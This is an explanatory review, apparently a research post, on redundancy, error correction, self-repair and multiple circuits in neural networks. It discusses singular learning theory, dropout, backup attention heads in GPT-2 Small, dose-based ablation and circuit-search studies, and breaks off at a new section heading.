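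An earlier version of the paper, *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, compares the design with the brain. Mammals have roughly ten grid spacings, each repeated 1,000 to 10,000 times. With ten spacings and 3,000 repetitions, the design tolerates noise of about 1.4 and a failure rate of about 70%, both above the estimates of about 0.5 and 50% for biological neurons. No one has yet verified whether the brain computes this way, but the design does show that a single scheme can contain both kinds of redundancy: thousands of interchangeable copies within each module and coded parts across modules.

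However, Zlokapa and colleagues calculated the network's weights. Their theorem proves that a fault-tolerant network can exist, but not that training would find one.

### Why would training favour error correction?

Engineers add redundancy because parts fail. The parts of a trained network rarely fail in everyday use, because the chip applies the same weights in almost exactly the same way every time, and usually only researchers delete attention heads. The argument from economy therefore seems to apply again.

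*Simple versus short* (Murfet, 2024) describes a setting in which learning favours error correction anyway. The learner is Bayesian, so it assigns a probability to every candidate program and updates these probabilities on examples. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer, runs each program by reading its symbols from a tape, and has some small chance of misreading each symbol. Ordinary programs are the special case in which this chance is zero for every symbol, so each one is surrounded by slightly noisy versions of itself. The probability that the learner assigns to a program and its nearby noisy versions depends on how many of those versions also predict the examples well.

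Suppose the machine has probability ε of misreading a particular symbol each time it uses that symbol. If one misreading spoils the answer, the chance of a wrong answer is proportional to ε. The relevant measure of error is roughly the square of that chance, so it grows as ε². If the program can recover from one misreading but not two, the measure grows as ε⁴. With 10,000 examples, the learner can rule out errors larger than about 1 in 10,000 on this measure, which limits ε to about 0.01 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second. The program that corrects errors therefore works over a range of ε about ten times as wide, and ends up with about ten times the probability, other things being equal.

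Singular learning theory expresses this through the learning coefficient λ. The probability of a program's neighbourhood shrinks roughly as n^(−λ) with n examples, so a lower λ is better. An unprotected symbol that matters independently of the others adds ½. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, prove that if a program recovers from any C misreadings, out of d possible kinds, then

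λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

Recovering from a single misreading therefore lowers the upper limit from d/2 to d/4. In Bayesian learning, which is known for preferring short programs, "simple" includes being robust as well as short.

The theorem covers only a chosen set of errors, and errors in a program's own correction routine may fall outside that set. The machine could misread the instructions for taking a vote, and a program cannot correct a mistake in its final step. Correction could still reduce the total error. For example, a program with 100 symbols that add ½ each has a total of 50. Protecting them against single errors brings this down to at most 25, so a voting routine with fewer than 50 unprotected symbols would lower the total.

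A more serious obstacle to applying this to neural networks is that the Turing machine rereads a symbol each time it uses it. A program can run the same calculation three times and take a vote, because the misreadings differ from run to run. If a network's weight is slightly off, it has the same wrong value every time, so all three runs would share the error. The network would need three separate sets of weights, and something closer to a median than a sum to combine them. If its output depends on two weights a and b only through a + b, an error in either weight has its full effect on the output. But one weight can rise while the other falls without changing the output, so together they add only ½ to λ, as a single weight would. In this simple case, the duplicate does not increase λ but gives no advantage, and weight decay treats it the same way.

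A machine can also tolerate errors without redundancy. Murfet and Troiani analyse a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. On six short strings, 24 of the 30 possible misreadings never change its answer when they occur once. This is mostly because they affect instructions that the machine does not reach, or things that no longer matter once it has found an A.

Murfet says nobody knows whether ordinary neural network training shares this preference, and suggests backup heads in language models as possible evidence. Even if it does, the preference would apply to a table of memorised answers as much as to a general procedure. It would therefore make redundancy more probable whether the network uses a single algorithm or a bag of heuristics.

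The mathematics might help separate the two more directly. Murfet and Troiani consider a program that sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with its own instructions. A misreading in one branch never causes mistakes on the other branch's inputs, so the matrix of second derivatives of the loss around the program contains a block of zeros. A collection of rules for separate contexts should produce a similar pattern, but overlapping rules, which are the ones that produce redundancy, would not.

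### Noise inside the network and during training

Networks may also generate noise internally. A commenter on Murfet's post points to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The commenter suggests that such a network runs many short programs at once and has to keep repairing the data they work on. If so, error correction would be useful even on hardware that makes no errors.

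Training adds more noise because each step uses a small random sample of the data. This perturbs the weights and probably makes it harder for them to settle where a slight change would do a lot of harm. That could favour error correction, but it could equally favour simpler solutions with fewer sensitive weights. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about evolution.

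The clearest case is dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step. This is the same fault that Zlokapa and colleagues protect against by repetition, except that here the engineers cause it on purpose. Suppose N neurons each contribute an equal share of an output v. Each drops out independently with probability q, and the method scales up the remaining neurons by 1/(1 − q) to compensate. The output is then right on average, with variance

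v²q / ((1 − q)N).

For v = 1 and q = 0.1, the variance is about 0.11 with one neuron and 0.011 with ten. Dropout therefore favors spreading the computation over many neurons, unlike weight decay.

But the formula depends only on how much each neuron contributes, so ten copies of one neuron reduce the variance exactly as much as ten neurons that use different heuristics and happen to agree. Dropout can therefore explain why networks trained with it are redundant, but not which kind of redundancy they have.

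## Backup attention heads and self-repair in language models

Dropout was also the first explanation researchers gave for the best-known backup attention heads in a language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56 logits.

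### The circuit and its backups

Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads that carries out a three-step procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Other heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three *name movers* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name movers* also attend to "Mary" but lower its score.

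To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit still worked, and the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. Other heads were now raising the score of "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest *backup name movers*.

In the intact model, four of these eight heads behave much like the ordinary name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses, which again gives "John". The backups therefore at first appear to be a mixture of duplicate name movers and heads that use different heuristics. If the latter four worked the same way after the ablation, they would not pick out "Mary".

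Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had trained the model to work with parts missing. They also thought it unlikely that training would select for perfect duplicates. Heads that overlap on one narrow task may well have different functions on other text.

### Repair without a replacement

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) challenged the dropout explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, which reported similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. One was how much the layer's output added directly to the answer's logit. The other was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

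The second figure was smaller than the first for most layers and prompts. It should have been at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, attention layer 20 added more to the answer after attention layer 18 was ablated. Later layers usually compensated only partially for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They also noticed that late MLP layers normally lowered the score of the most likely token, but did so less after an ablation.

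*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how a reduction of this kind can look like repair. It studies head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), one of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

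In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Without the name movers, that prediction is much weaker, so the head suppresses it less and "Mary" recovers part of its lost score. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair on this task to the two negative name movers. The backups instead attended more to "Mary" once the name movers were removed, which raised its score.

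Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a simple example. If an early component adds x to the right answer's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, deleting the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair, although no component has taken over the deleted one's function.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single heads in several families of models. They found it for many of the later heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model did better without the head. They doubted that one mechanism would explain all this, and identified two that contribute.

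The first is normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model then divides by a smaller number S′ and magnifies everything that remains. If the head contributed d, the change in the right token's logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × d.

If a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head leaves 14.5, which is scaled up to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output. On average, this effect made up for about 30% of an ablated head's contribution, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication.

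The second mechanism involves a few neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one ablated head's contribution in over 40% of cases. These neurons often lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

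### Repair as repeated refinement

Rushing and Nanda also discuss the more speculative *iterative inference* hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error, so many layers repeat much the same step.

A method for finding square roots shows why this would produce self-repair. It finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Skipping one of five steps still gives an answer that is right to many decimal places, because the next step reduces the remaining error. The steps form a single algorithm, and none of them is a backup for another.

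Some evidence suggests that the backups fit this description. On ordinary text, they sometimes move names even when the name movers are intact. They also begin to move names when they receive the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both kinds of head seem to respond to some signal that a name is needed, with the earlier ones usually responding first. When Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output to its input, some heads contributed less, as one would expect if a head's output also marked its job as done.

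If such a signal exists, it is apparently not the prediction of "Mary" itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed that component from the change that the backups read after an ablation, most backups compensated about as much as before. In Pythia, a later family of models, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) cut only the direct connections from the heads that retrieve the name to the backups. The backups hardly responded, so they seem to react to a wider change in the network.

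The hypothesis does not explain all the evidence. Other heads in Rushing and Nanda's experiment contributed more, not less, when they received their own output. Heads that do basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups, although Rushing and Nanda call that evidence anecdotal. The circuit for the indirect object task is also hard to describe as one repeated step, because it has distinct stages in which some heads prepare information that only later heads use.

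### Ablation as a dose

All these studies compare an intact model with a damaged one, but two measurements can't show whether a later component switched on after the damage or had been responding to the earlier component all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore varies the amount of damage.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

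Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint between the two and Δ the difference a′ − a. The experimenter sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where λ is the *dose*. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. At λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the partner.

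An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which is a larger change than swapping in its value from the false statement. For the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's signal that the statement is false instead of removing it.

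With the core held at some dose, Ahmad and colleagues then measured what each later component contributed. They replaced its activation with the one it would have on the partner statement, where they held the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the lead of the right verdict fell. The result, E, is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. For most components it followed a simple law,

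E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how the component responds to the core. A component with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, which opposes it. The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an "own" of about −0.39 and a slope of −0.40, so in the intact model it takes about 0.79 logits away from the right verdict. It takes away only 0.39 when the core is neutral, and almost nothing when the core has its partner's value. A researcher who only neutralised the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.4 and might call it a backup, even though it was still taking logits away from the right verdict.

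Some counterweights do start to push toward the right verdict at more extreme doses. At those doses the core pushes toward the wrong verdict harder than it normally pushes toward the right one, so a component that opposes the core will push toward the right verdict whether or not it has any information of its own.

### What the straight line rules out

A component that switches on only after damage should stay at its resting level when the dose λ falls slightly below 1, and change once the damage passes some threshold. A component that responds in proportion to λ starts changing immediately, and at λ = ½ it has covered a quarter of the distance between its values at λ = 1 and λ = −1. A straight-line response is therefore evidence that the component was responding to the core before the damage.

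Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of the core, mostly single neurons and parts of attention heads. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. They fitted the lines to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict new measurements at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model.

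Components whose input weights align more strongly with the core's output also tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Ablation doesn't change the weights, so this supports the idea that the coupling existed before the ablation. However, the alignment predicts a component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

The evidence that the responses are exactly linear is weaker than the word "law" suggests. A component counted among the 68 if its slope was reliably different from zero, regardless of how well a line fit. A quadratic curve predicted the held-out points with about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the responses bend slightly. Beyond λ = −1 they level off and the law fails. Each point is also an average over several hundred pairs of statements, and that average would form a straight line even if a component switched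 on abruptly for each pair, as long as the thresholds were spread evenly over the range.

Ahmad and colleagues also limit their claim. They studied one task and read the answer at a single token, and they leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. They chose components whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general.

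They repeated the test on a circuit they had not chosen, the one in GPT-2 Small. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names were swapped and applied doses to two of the three name movers. Ten other heads in the circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. These were five backup name movers, the third ordinary name mover and head 10.7. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the magnitude of the next largest.

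Of the remaining three heads, two were backups that barely responded. The third, the other negative name mover, responded along a curve, which became a straight line once Ahmad and colleagues applied the dose to head 10.7 as well. The count of seven depends somewhat on the choice of measurements. Without the measurement at λ = 1, two of the seven no longer pass, and a head that comes too early in the model to respond does pass. With a different reference for the measurement, all ten pass.

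### Do the backups amount to a second implementation?

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are partly active even in the intact model, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as dormant until the name movers fail. On the paper's sentences, the right name led by 2.57 logits in the intact model and by 2.29 after Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers. The eight backups together contributed 0.57 logits before the removal, about a third of the 1.68 they contributed afterward. Their contribution grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers.

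When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their intact outputs, the lead fell by more than half a logit further than it did when the backups could respond. The backups' response was therefore causing part of the recovery. This result doesn't distinguish a spare mechanism from a counterweight, because a counterweight held at its intact output would also lower the lead by continuing to oppose a signal that was no longer there.

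In the other result, removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate losses. Under the law, the damage from removing a component is own + γ in the intact model and own once the core is neutral, so it is larger in the second case if γ is negative. Any component with a negative slope therefore makes the joint damage exceed the sum, even if it only ever works against the right answer.

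The constant "own" is more informative here than the slope. If a component only opposes the core, its contribution can rise to zero once the core's signal is gone, but no higher. The Mistral neuron's contribution stays below zero when the core is neutral. The backups in GPT-2 Small contribute clearly more than zero. With all three name movers gone, they supply 1.68 of the 2.29-logit lead, so they must be writing "Mary" to the output themselves.

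This also means that Ahmad and colleagues use "counterweight" for more than components that constantly oppose the answer. One of their counterweights in Mistral-7B adds about 0.22 logits to the right verdict in the intact model and about 0.30 when the core is neutral. It could equally be described as supporting the verdict while partly opposing the core, or as a backup that always contributes something and contributes more when needed. Both descriptions give the same line. Ahmad and colleagues are therefore right that the backups respond to the name movers in the intact model, but the negative slopes don't show that the backups merely stop opposing the answer.

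Repeated refinement predicts the same line again. Suppose a later layer adds a fraction α of the gap between a target score T and the current score s. If an earlier head contributes cλ to that score, so that s = s₀ + cλ, the later layer adds

α(T − s₀) − αcλ.

This has the form own + γλ, where the slope γ is negative and "own" is positive whenever the draft falls short of the target. The dose experiment is evidence against a component that stays inactive until something else fails, but it can't distinguish a component that counteracts the others from one that applies the same correction again.

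Gupta and colleagues estimated how much each mechanism contributes to self-repair on the indirect object task. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, removing the ten most important name-retrieving heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and a change in normalisation about 0.14. The other 0.51 came from all the remaining heads and MLP layers. Some of that 0.51 could also come from weaker suppression, since it includes the effect of any neurons that had been lowering the right name's score. Still, copy suppression alone does not explain the repair in this model.

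Gupta and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes. The larger models repaired themselves less well, the opposite of what one might expect if spare capacity led networks to store spare copies. After losing 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model recovered completely, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. This was partly because the larger model had less suppression to release, equal to about 5% of the right name's lead, compared with 25% in the smaller model. The larger model did still have backups, since it lost another 0.3 logits when the researchers kept 34 responding heads from adjusting.

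So some backups can do the name movers' job, but it is less clear whether they do it in the same way. They are not exact copies, because they attend to "Mary" less while the name movers are active. But four of the eight already resemble name movers in the intact model, and the backups move names when they receive the name movers' input. Those four seem best described as a second instance of the same step, whether one calls it a copy or another round of refinement. The other four might be distinct heuristics. To find out, someone would have to examine what they copy after the ablation, because their behavior in the intact model would mostly lead them to "John".

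Even if those four do use rules of their own, they replace only the last step of the procedure. The clearest case of different methods for one job comes earlier in the circuit. Some heads find the first "John" by looking for the same name. Others, called induction heads, find it using information about "John" that another head has already copied to the following word. Both send the result to the same later heads, which use it to turn attention away from "John". A single procedure can therefore use more than one method for the same step, much as a child doing column addition might recall some sums and count out others.

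Wang and colleagues also tried sentences that undermine the earlier steps by mentioning both names twice. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives a bottle of milk to somebody, who should be Mary. GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time on these sentences, compared with 0.7% on ordinary ones. The backup heads were all intact, but they only back up the last step, so they are not much help when the information that step needs is already misleading.

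## Several different circuits for one task

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand. Programs can now search for circuits automatically, and often find a different one on each run. If each of these circuits can do the task alone, a network may contain many complete methods for it, rather than one method with a few backup heads.

Two studies from 2026 interpret such results in nearly opposite ways. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues describe the circuits they found as competing mechanisms, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues think theirs all carry out the same computation.

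### A search that avoids earlier circuits

Chen and colleagues treat GPT-2 Small as a graph of about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to a later component's input. To test a circuit on the indirect object task, they set every edge outside the circuit to zero and check whether the model still scores the right name above the wrong one.

Their search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts one number, l, for each edge. A standard function σ turns this into a value between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search minimises the sum

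L_fidelity + λ₁ L_sparsity + λ₂ L_complete + λ₃ L_overlap,

where the λs set the weight of each term. The fidelity term penalises wrong answers, and the sparsity term penalises keeping many edges. The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task without it. Chen and colleagues added the overlap term, which is the sum of σ(l) over the edges of an earlier circuit, divided by the number of edges in the whole graph. It pushes each new search away from what the last one found.

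This produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small but about twice what chance would give. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. On grammar tasks and on completing the documentation of Python functions, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

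Chen and colleagues then repeated the search until they had twenty circuits, with an average of about 930 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 edges appeared in all twenty. This looks more like evidence for a common core than against one, although Chen and colleagues interpret it as evidence against. Twenty random sets of edges of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all twenty, and they would cover about 14,300 different edges, whereas the twenty circuits covered 7,382. The 11 edges alone have an accuracy of over 90%.

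Among those 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found three that together reach 86.7% accuracy without the others. They form a chain from the word embeddings to the MLP block in layer 0, then to attention head 10.7, then to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more. Removing any two lowers it to about 31%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model picks the wrong name more often than the right one. The effect of the second removal is puzzling because the first already breaks the chain, so the second must lower accuracy by some other route.

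The three edges together are harder to do without. When Chen and colleagues barred their search from using them, they found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They did find good circuits when they split the sentences into two halves, one where the right answer is the first name mentioned and one where it is the second. But within either half, a circuit could succeed by always choosing the name in that position, without detecting which name occurs twice. So success on each half doesn't show that the model can do the whole task without the three edges.

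### Does the intact model use these circuits?

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits, unlike backup heads, are already active when the model runs normally. This must be true in one sense, because edges carry signals in the intact model whether or not a search selects them. But choosing 1,000 edges out of 32,500 is a kind of training, and it could assemble a method that the intact model doesn't use.

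The three-edge circuit may be an example. In the intact model, head 10.7 suppresses the right answer, "Mary", as McDougall and colleagues found. In the three-edge circuit, the head still receives the information it copies, but none about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every word. Because "John" occurs twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, the head would lower the score of "John" about twice as much, and the circuit would answer "Mary". If so, the circuit is using a heuristic, counting names. Sentences that mention each name twice would be a good test, because the counts would be equal.

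The two larger circuits don't seem to back each other up either. Removing the first from the full model leaves 93% of the second's edges intact, but accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit. The search's completeness term also favors circuits whose removal does this much damage. By contrast, GPT-2 Small still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one when all three name movers are removed.

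How much circuits differ also depends on the goal of the search. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when they only had to favour the right name over the other, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the variety probably comes from the first goal being easier to meet, since any circuit that ranks the two names correctly will do.

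### Why so many circuits can agree

Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation based on counting. Suppose that a circuit's effect on the model's scores is the sum of fixed contributions from its edges. A network with 40 edges has about 848 million possible circuits of 10 edges. If the score on each prompt can take 100 distinguishable values, there are only 100 million possible sets of results on four prompts, so at least two circuits must give the same results on all four. When enough circuits share the same results, some of them must have few edges in common.

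Two circuits can produce slightly different scores and still both have perfect accuracy. If the right answer scores at least γ higher than every other answer, and a circuit changes each score by less than γ/2, the right answer still has the highest score.

This makes it unsurprising that many circuits pass the same test. But the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and both could still disagree with the full model. The theorem assumes that circuits' scores stay close to the full model's. It also assumes that edges contribute roughly independently, which is doubtful when a circuit omits 96% of them. The guarantee also weakens as the test grows. In the example, a fifth prompt raises the number of possible results to 10 billion, so no two circuits have to agree.

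### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. They sorted words by frequency in the training data into four bands, each with 703 words of matching lengths. They also added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran three circuit searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

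The search method ACDC works backward through the network and tries removing one edge at a time. To remove an edge, it swaps the edge's signal for the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If the output hardly changes, ACDC leaves the edge out.

In all five models, two circuits for the same band overlapped more than two circuits for different bands, which initially suggested that the circuits were specialised. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands scored only 72% on the rare ones. But circuits for the same band overlapped by only 38.5% in that model, compared with 36.6% for different bands, so most of the variation came from repeating the search on new samples of words.

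This could happen when either of two edges can carry the same information. The search can remove one, but then it has to keep the other, and a tiny difference in the data may determine which one stays.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added edges found for one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Edges that carried out a special method for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. Across the five models, between 81% and 97% of the gain transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by no more than 3 points.

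An advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on the edges' own band remained in every model. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the use of corrupted prompts, because it vanished when they set the removed edges to zero. But zeroing also left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so there was little left to measure. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was as large as 7 points in two models, though too variable to be statistically significant. The edges may therefore still be slightly specialised.

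The circuits also had much more in common than a strict comparison suggests. In the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges found in at least three conditions made up at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit excludes any edge that the search could sometimes replace with another. For the same reason, the 11 edges common to all twenty of Chen and colleagues' circuits may understate how much those circuits share.

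The shared core includes induction heads, which the indirect object circuit also has. Here they find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this pattern appeared in all five conditions.

### Counting edges or components

Researchers can evaluate the same circuit in two ways that give very different results. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation, which is more common, keeps all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was 12–62% at edge level and 51–99% at source level. In the largest model, the difference was 85 percentage points.

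Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect and hide differences between circuits that use the same components. The effect would be large for Chen and colleagues' two circuits, because each involves about 70% of the model's components, and keeping all of those components' outgoing edges would restore most of the network. The two circuits share 64% of the components they use, compared with about 54% expected by chance, so they differ mostly in how they connect components.

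### Would these tests detect a second method?

Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions to get evidence that did not depend on any circuit. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output changed to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Using prompts from the same band instead changed the rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

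However, the copying worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the residual stream probably already contains the answer. The result is good evidence that the models represent the chosen word in the same format for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that they find it in the same way. The models process rare words somewhat differently, settling on the answer 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The cause of this difference is unclear.

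A failure to find two methods means little unless the tests can detect two methods when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt started with one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. If it started with the other cue, the model had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a table memorised during training.

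Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer disrupted copying but not the memorised table, while ablating the MLP blocks disrupted the table but not copying. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on those six.

| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Share of the gain that transfers |
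|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words (largest Pythia model) | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |
| Copying and memorised table (average of six models) | 78.9% | 21.1% | −6% |

The tests clearly detected the two rules. Edges found for one rule did not help with the other, and on average made it slightly worse. But this was an easy case, since the researchers had selected models in which the rules used separate groups of components. The experiment doesn't show that the tests would separate two heuristics in an ordinary language model, which might share most of their components and agree on most inputs.

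The transfer test could also miss small advantages. Depending on the model, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or among the features inside a component. For example, a single head could use one feature for rare words and another for common words, and the circuit's edges would look the same for both.

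A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Between 94% and 99% of the gain from added edges transferred, and circuits for different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on the same band.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A search can return different circuits because it is unstable, because many small subsets of one computation each pass the test, or because the model has several independent ways to do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for the first two explanations, and say that their results are compatible with the third but don't establish it. The same seems true of Chen and colleagues' results. To show that two circuits are independent, researchers would need evidence that each still works in the full model after the other is removed, or that the two make different mistakes, though circuits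 with almost perfect accuracy make too few mistakes to compare.

### When the tests cannot choose

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contains 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit has about 536 interpretations as a diagram of logic gates.

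One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Either interpretation can fit, depending on how we interpret the other neurons.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other computes "A without B, or B without A". In total, 159 ways of matching these algorithms to the network's neurons passed every interchange intervention, and each algorithm had some of them.

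The median number of interpretations grew from 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. These totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate interpretations, so they overstate how many different algorithms fit.

All 85 XOR circuits give the right answer for every combination of inputs, so none of them is a mere heuristic. This weakens the inference from many circuits to many heuristics. A network can contain dozens of complete circuits even for a task this simple.

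The paper calls such explanations non-identifiable, a term from statistics, because the tests do not single one out. It discusses the possibility that no evidence ever will. Physicists, for instance, can describe mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable as long as each predicts what the network does and helps people control it.

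That is reasonable when the explanations always make the same predictions, as the two versions of mechanics do. It is less helpful for choosing between a single algorithm and a bag of heuristics, because those may predict different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and an experimenter can test for the difference.

The paper also suggests stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states. For the neuron that adds, calling it an OR gate ignores the difference between 1 and 2, and calling it an AND gate ignores the difference between 0 and 1. Saying that it counts its inputs accounts for all three values. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from describing everything with gates that are either on or off. According to the paper, preferring the smallest explanation would probably not be enough, and in its experiments this did not narrow the candidates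 to one.

### The same repetition after different prompts

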